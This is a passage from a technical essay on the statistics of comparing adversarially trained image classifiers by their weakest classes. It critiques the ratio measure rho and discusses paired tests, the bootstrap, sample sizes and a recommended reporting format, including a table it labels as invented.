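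$$\sqrt{0.74^2+1^2+1^2}=1.6\ \text{points}$$

and the gain falls to 1.8 standard errors. Any training standard deviation above 0.9 points would be enough to take the result below the usual 5 per cent threshold. Averaging over 40 classes should steady the score, but nobody can tell from one run per method whether it steadies it that much.

In CFOL's favour, the Tiny-ImageNet experiment used the settings chosen for the other datasets, so tuning on Tiny-ImageNet did not bias the result.

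### The ratio measure ρ

Methods that help the worst class often lower the average, so Li and Liu introduced a measure, ρ, that combines the two changes. Let $W$ be the worst-class accuracy and $A$ the average accuracy:

$$\rho=\frac{W_{\text{new}}-W_{\text{base}}}{W_{\text{base}}}-\frac{A_{\text{base}}-A_{\text{new}}}{A_{\text{base}}}$$

The first term is the relative gain on the worst class, and the second is the relative loss in the average. A higher ρ is meant to indicate a better method. Lee and colleagues adopted the measure for DAFA. Their printed formula reverses the sign of the second term, which would raise ρ when the average falls, but their published values follow Li and Liu's version.

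Zhi and colleagues propose a "fairness elasticity coefficient", which divides the exponential of ρ's first term by the exponential of its second. It therefore equals $e^{\rho}$ and ranks methods in the same order as ρ.

On CIFAR-100, Lee and colleagues report a worst-class score of 1.33 per cent for TRADES and 2.33 per cent for DAFA, while the average fell from 25.60 to 25.08. This gives

$$\rho=\frac{2.33-1.33}{1.33}-\frac{25.60-25.08}{25.60}=0.75-0.02=0.73$$

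On CIFAR-10, DAFA raised the worst class from 21.31 to 30.53 per cent, nine times as large a gain, and ρ is only 0.42. The same thing happens in all three papers:

| Paper | Method | Dataset | Attack | Worst class, before and after (%) | Gain in images | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Liu | WAT | CIFAR-10 | PGD | 25.2, 36.6 | 114 of 1,000 | 0.40 |
| Li and Liu | FRL | CIFAR-100 | CW | 1, 2 | 1 of 100 | 0.90 |
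| Lee and colleagues | DAFA | CIFAR-10 | A³ | 21.3, 30.5 | 92 of 1,000 | 0.42 |
| Lee and colleagues | DAFA | CIFAR-100 | A³ | 1.3, 2.3 | 1 of 100 | 0.73 |
| Zhi and colleagues | CODAT | CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | 18.8, 32.3 | 135 of 1,000 | 0.71 |
| Zhi and colleagues | CODAT | CIFAR-100 | AutoAttack | 1, 2 | 1 of 100 | 1.03 |

(CW is the Carlini–Wagner attack, and A³ is a faster relative of AutoAttack.)

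One test image can reverse a comparison between training methods. In Li and Liu's CIFAR-100 results, TRADES scores 1 per cent on the worst class under both CW and AutoAttack, while the reweighting version of FRL scores 2 per cent under CW and 1 per cent under AutoAttack. The ρ of this version of FRL is 0.900 under CW and −0.105 under AutoAttack. Under CW, it classified 248 fewer of the 10,000 test images correctly than TRADES did, but in ρ the one extra correct image in the worst class far outweighs that loss.

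ρ can give absurd results when the baseline's worst class scores very low. The CW results include a baseline with a worst class at 1 per cent and an average of 24.87 per cent. A model that scored exactly 2 per cent on every class would have lost almost all of that robustness, yet its ρ would be $1-0.92=0.08$, which counts as an improvement.

Small changes in the baseline affect ρ as much as the new method does. Lee and colleagues also tested DAFA on CIFAR-100 under the training settings of earlier methods. With a baseline of 2.00 per cent, a gain of 0.60 points gave a ρ of 0.28. With a baseline of 1.07 per cent, a gain of 0.80 points gave 0.73, and with a baseline of 1.00 per cent, a gain of 1.00 point gave 0.97. On average, the worst class never gained more than one correctly classified image.

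Such ratios are very imprecise when the survivor counts are small. The logarithm of the ratio of two small counts $X_0$ and $X_1$ has a standard error of about $\sqrt{1/X_0+1/X_1}$. For counts of 1 and 2 this is 1.2, so a measured ratio of 2 has a 95 per cent interval from about 0.2 to 22. The approximation is crude with a count of 1, but no better method would make the interval narrow. For DAFA on CIFAR-10, the corresponding interval for ρ is about 0.22 to 0.65, before allowing for selection of the worst class or for training variation.

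Training variation alone leaves the CIFAR-100 result in doubt. Lee and colleagues report scores of 1.33 ± 0.94 per cent for TRADES and 2.33 ± 0.47 per cent for DAFA over three seeds. These figures match runs that scored 0, 2 and 2 per cent for TRADES and 2, 2 and 3 per cent for DAFA. A t-test on six such scores gives a p-value of 0.25.

ρ is undefined when the baseline's worst class scores zero, so it can't be used for CFOL on either CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet. Reporting two differences in percentage points, one for the weak classes and one for the average, avoids all of these problems and lets readers decide how to weigh one against the other.

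### Comparing two models on the same images

In practice, both models are tested on the same images, and both tend to fail on the unusually hard ones. The tests so far ignore this and treat the models as if they were tested on separate sets of images. A paired test takes the shared images into account, but it requires each model's result on every image, which papers rarely publish.

McNemar's test is the standard paired test for right-or-wrong results. Let $b$ be the number of images that only model A classifies correctly under attack, and $c$ the number that only model B does. Images that both models get right, or both get wrong, cancel out of the difference:

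$$\hat p_B-\hat p_A=\frac{c-b}{n}$$

If the models are equally robust, each of the $b+c$ remaining images is equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. The two-sided p-value is therefore

$$2\sum_{i=0}^{\min(b,c)}\binom{b+c}{i}\Big/2^{\,b+c}$$

or 1 if this exceeds 1.

Suppose model A classifies 8 of the 50 teapots correctly and model B classifies 15. Fisher's exact test, which ignores the pairing, gives a p-value of 0.15. If A is right on only one teapot that B gets wrong, then $b=1$ and $c=8$, and McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.04. If the models disagree more often, with $b=6$ and $c=13$, the McNemar p-value is 0.17. Both cases have the same accuracies, so readers can't tell from those alone which one applies.

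Pairing helps more when the models succeed and fail on the same images more often. In Jordan's data on unattacked CIFAR-10 images, about 60 per cent of the image-sampling variance was common to all seeds. If two training methods shared that much, pairing would remove about 60 per cent of the variance of their difference, but different methods probably share less.

McNemar's test works for a class named in advance, or for a fixed list of classes with their images pooled. It does not apply directly to a worst-fraction score, because each model has its own worst classes. Comparing the two models requires a single list of classes chosen using other data, such as validation images or an independent set of published results.

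Choosing the baseline's worst classes with the same test images used to compare the methods would favour the new method. Suppose all 200 classes have a true rate of 20 per cent under both methods, and the baseline's 40 lowest-scoring classes average 12.4 per cent, which is 7.6 points too low. If 60 per cent of that shortfall comes from images that are hard for both models, the new model averages $20-0.6\times7.6=15.4$ per cent on those classes. It then appears to gain 3 points on them, even though its true rate is the same as the baseline's.

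Sorting a chart by the baseline's scores can create the same illusion. In one figure for CIFAR-100 and STL-10, Pethick and colleagues sort both models' classes by the baseline's accuracy to make comparison easier. When class scores are noisy, this makes the new method look better on the left of the chart and worse on the right, even if each class's true accuracy is the same under both models. The effect should be small on STL-10, which has 800 test images per class, and larger on CIFAR-100.

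### Resampling images, classes and runs

To put an interval around a difference in worst-fraction scores, a researcher can use a bootstrap that repeats the whole evaluation, including the choice of classes. With $R$ training runs per method, each round goes as follows:

1. Draw $R$ runs at random from each method's $R$ runs, allowing repeats.
2. For each class, draw 50 images at random from its 50, again allowing repeats, and use the same draw for every model.
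3. For each drawn run, recompute all 200 class scores, find the 40 lowest and average them.
4. Average the results over the runs of each method and take the difference between methods.

After several thousand rounds, the standard deviation of the differences estimates the standard error. Step 2 keeps the pairing, and drawing within classes keeps exactly 50 images per class. Step 3 lets the list of worst classes change from round to round, as it would on a new test set.

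Three runs are too few for step 1. Resampling $R$ runs gives a variance that is on average $(R-1)/R$ times the correct value, so with three runs the training part of the standard error is about 18 per cent too low. Ten runs would reduce this shortfall to 5 per cent. With three runs, one round in nine also draws the same run three times for a given method.

The bootstrap estimates the interval's width much more reliably than its location because resampling adds the sampling noise a second time, as it does with the variance between classes. With 200 equal classes at 20 per cent, the measured worst-20-per-cent score averages 12.4, while the resampled scores average between 9 and 10. An interval taken from the percentiles of the resampled scores would therefore be too low. It is better to centre the interval on the measured difference and take only the standard error from the bootstrap. This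 still leaves the original bias in the difference, which a researcher can estimate by simulating test sets from a beta-binomial model fitted to each method.

The bootstrap fails for the single worst class. In the same example, the measured minimum averages 6.2 per cent and the resampled minimum averages 2.5 per cent. A 95 per cent percentile interval would typically run from 0 to 6 per cent, although the true value is 20 per cent. The usual bias correction assumes that resampling lowers the minimum by as much as the original sampling did. It would add $6.2-2.5=3.7$ points to the measured minimum, giving 9.9 per cent, about half the true value.

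It also fails when the measured minimum is zero, because the minimum is zero in every round and the interval has no width. For a single model, the Clopper–Pearson bounds on the true minimum are valid in both situations, although wide.

### How many images and runs a comparison needs

Before running an experiment, a researcher can calculate how large a test set it needs. Suppose the aim is to tell a true rate of 10 per cent from one of 15 per cent in a class named in advance, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. Without pairing, the number of images is

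$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big(0.10\times0.90+0.15\times0.85\big)}{(0.15-0.10)^2}\approx680$$

Tiny-ImageNet has only 600 images per class, including the training images and the test images without public labels. With 50 images, the chance of detecting the difference is about 12 per cent.

The next table gives the true rate that the better model would need for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference when the other model's rate is 10 per cent. The last column assumes that pairing removes 60 per cent of the variance.

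| Images | Rate needed without pairing (%) | Rate needed with pairing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 32 | 23 |
| 100 | 25 | 19 |
| 680 | 15 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 14 | 12.5 |
| 2,000 | 13 | 12 |

With 50 images, a difference is detectable only if one model is about three times as robust as the other on that class, or more than twice as robust if the comparison is paired. The last row is for 40 Tiny-ImageNet classes chosen in advance. Across those classes, a gain of 2 or 3 points is detectable, and the published gains on weak Tiny-ImageNet classes are about that size.

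Comparing two training methods takes several runs of each, even with unlimited test images. To detect a 5-point difference, a t-test would need about 6 runs per method if the standard deviation across training runs is 2.5 points, and about 17 if it is 5 points, which is roughly the figure for CFOL's worst class on CIFAR-10. Three seeds per method can therefore confirm a very large effect but not a moderate one.

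### Reporting practice in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers on fairer adversarial training report different scores on datasets with few images per class. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (June 2025) reports scores for the worst 10 per cent of classes on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, whereas Zhi and colleagues (January 2025) report scores for the single worst class on CIFAR-100. Both papers also give the average accuracy and use several attacks, including AutoAttack. Their results tables contain no intervals or spread over seeds, while Lee and colleagues (2024) gave a ± figure over three seeds for every score.

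Zhi and colleagues write that CODAT "substantially improves" worst-class robust accuracy on CIFAR-100. With CODAT, the worst class had 4 correct images under PGD, 3 under CW and 2 under AutoAttack, compared with 2, 2 and 1 for standard adversarial training. CFOL has the same three worst-class scores. The two methods differ more clearly in average accuracy, where CODAT leads by 3.4 points under PGD, 0.9 under CW and 2.2 under AutoAttack. With 10,000 images, the PGD and AutoAttack leads are well beyond sampling noise.

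In the same table, all four of WAT's averages are whole numbers: 53.00 per cent on clean images and 29.00, 27.00 and 26.00 under the attacks. With 10,000 test images this would almost never happen by chance, so someone probably rounded them. The rounding error could be up to half a point, which is close to the standard error of the comparison.

The ABSLD results on Tiny-ImageNet are stronger, though uneven. The scores cover the worst 10 per cent of classes, although the caption says only "worst robustness". Out of 1,000 images, ABSLD classified 46 correctly under PGD, 34 under CW and 23 under AutoAttack, while RSLAD classified 41, 15 and 9. An unpaired test gives p-values of 0.58, 0.006 and 0.01. Fair-ARD, another fairness method built on distillation, classified 43, 27 and 12 correctly, and none of the three differences between it and ABSLD is significant at the 5 per cent level.

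On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18 network, ABSLD scored 5.6 per cent on the worst tenth of classes under AutoAttack, and the best of ten other methods scored 4.9. That lead is seven images in 1,000, or 0.7 standard errors. The best of ten scores usually owes something to luck, so this comparison favours the other methods. With MobileNet-v2, ABSLD's lead over the best competitor was 27 images, or 2.7 standard errors. The two leads together are better evidence than either alone, but both networks were tested on the same images, so the results share part of the image-sampling error.

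The rules for choosing a checkpoint also differ. The ABSLD experiments select one by a combined score, while Lee and colleagues average the last five epochs. On datasets other than CIFAR-10, however, Lee and colleagues tried various settings for the competing methods and published the one with the highest worst-class robust accuracy. This favors those methods, but it also inflates their scores to the extent that the winning setting scored highest by chance.

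Recent evaluations on ImageNet, such as those of Wang (2026) and of Reznik and colleagues (2026), mostly concern overall accuracy. *GF-Score* (2026) names a weakest class, but by its certified margin rather than its accuracy under attack. None of the papers discussed here gives an interval for the robust accuracy of the weakest classes on Tiny-ImageNet, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet, but this is a small group of papers, and others may report more.

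### A recommended report

A comparison of training methods on Tiny-ImageNet should focus on the difference in average accuracy under attack over each method's worst 20 per cent of classes, with a confidence interval that accounts for variation across both test images and training runs. The researcher should choose the fraction of classes, the attack and the rule for selecting a checkpoint before running the test. The researcher should also report average accuracy over all classes, because fairer methods often lower it, and the number of classes with no correctly classified images under attack, because the worst-20-per-cent average would hide these complete failures.

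The specimen below contains invented results for two methods.

The comparison uses Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes and 50 test images per class, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. PGD is run on every image, then AutoAttack on the images the model still classifies correctly. Each method is trained five times. The checkpoint is chosen by worst-20-per-cent accuracy on 50 validation images per class, taken from the training data, and the test set is used only once. The intervals come from a bootstrap that resamples both images and runs and chooses the worst classes again in each round.

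| Measure | Baseline | New method | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Worst 20% of classes (main measure)** | 4.2% (84 of 2,000) | 5.7% (114 of 2,000) | +1.5 | 0.3 to 2.7 |
| All classes | 20.4% | 19.5% | −0.9 | −1.5 to −0.3 |
| All classes, no attack | 47.6% | 46.9% | −0.7 | −1.5 to 0.1 |
| Spread between classes (noise-corrected standard deviation) | 12.6 | 10.3 | −2.3 | −3.6 to −1.0 |
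| Classes with no survivors, mean per run | 4.8 | 2.4 | −2.4 | −5.0 to 0.2 |
| Teapot (class named in advance) | 12.4% | 16.8% | +4.4 | −4 to 13 |
| Worst class | 0% in all 5 runs | 0% in 4 of 5 runs | not tested | – |

Based on this table, the new method probably improves the weak classes by between a fraction of a point and three points, and lowers the average by about one point. It also narrows the gaps between classes. The data do not show whether it reduces the number of complete failures, and they provide almost no information about teapots.

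The researcher should note under the table that both worst-20-per-cent scores are biased downward, probably by more for the new method. If the researcher has fitted a beta-binomial model, they can also give the estimated true averages there.

The most useful addition to the reported results is a file with one bit for each image, showing whether it survived the attack. For 10,000 images, this takes 1,250 bytes per model. With these files, anyone can run a paired test against a later method, choose a different fraction, or check whether every model fails on the same images. The file has to identify the images and the attack settings so that later researchers can run the same attack on the same images.

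### Whether to publish a worst-class score at all

The case against publishing a worst-class score with 50 images per class is that readers will rank methods by it. The score moves in coarse steps, is biased and is often zero, so one image classified correctly by chance can put a method in first place. An interval in the next column may not stop readers from ranking by the score, because a bold number attracts more attention. On Tiny-ImageNet, CFA and ABSLD both replaced the worst-class score with a tail average.

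However, omitting the worst-class score can hide a complete failure on one class, which barely changes a tail average. A high worst-class score also puts a lower bound on the true rate of every class. Earlier papers report the score too, so omitting it would make comparisons with them harder.

The worst-class score is worth publishing as a warning about one model, provided that it appears as a count, such as "0 of 50", beside the number of classes that share it. Reports should not use the score, or any ratio computed from it, to rank training methods. The score will become more useful if models improve enough that a zero is rare.
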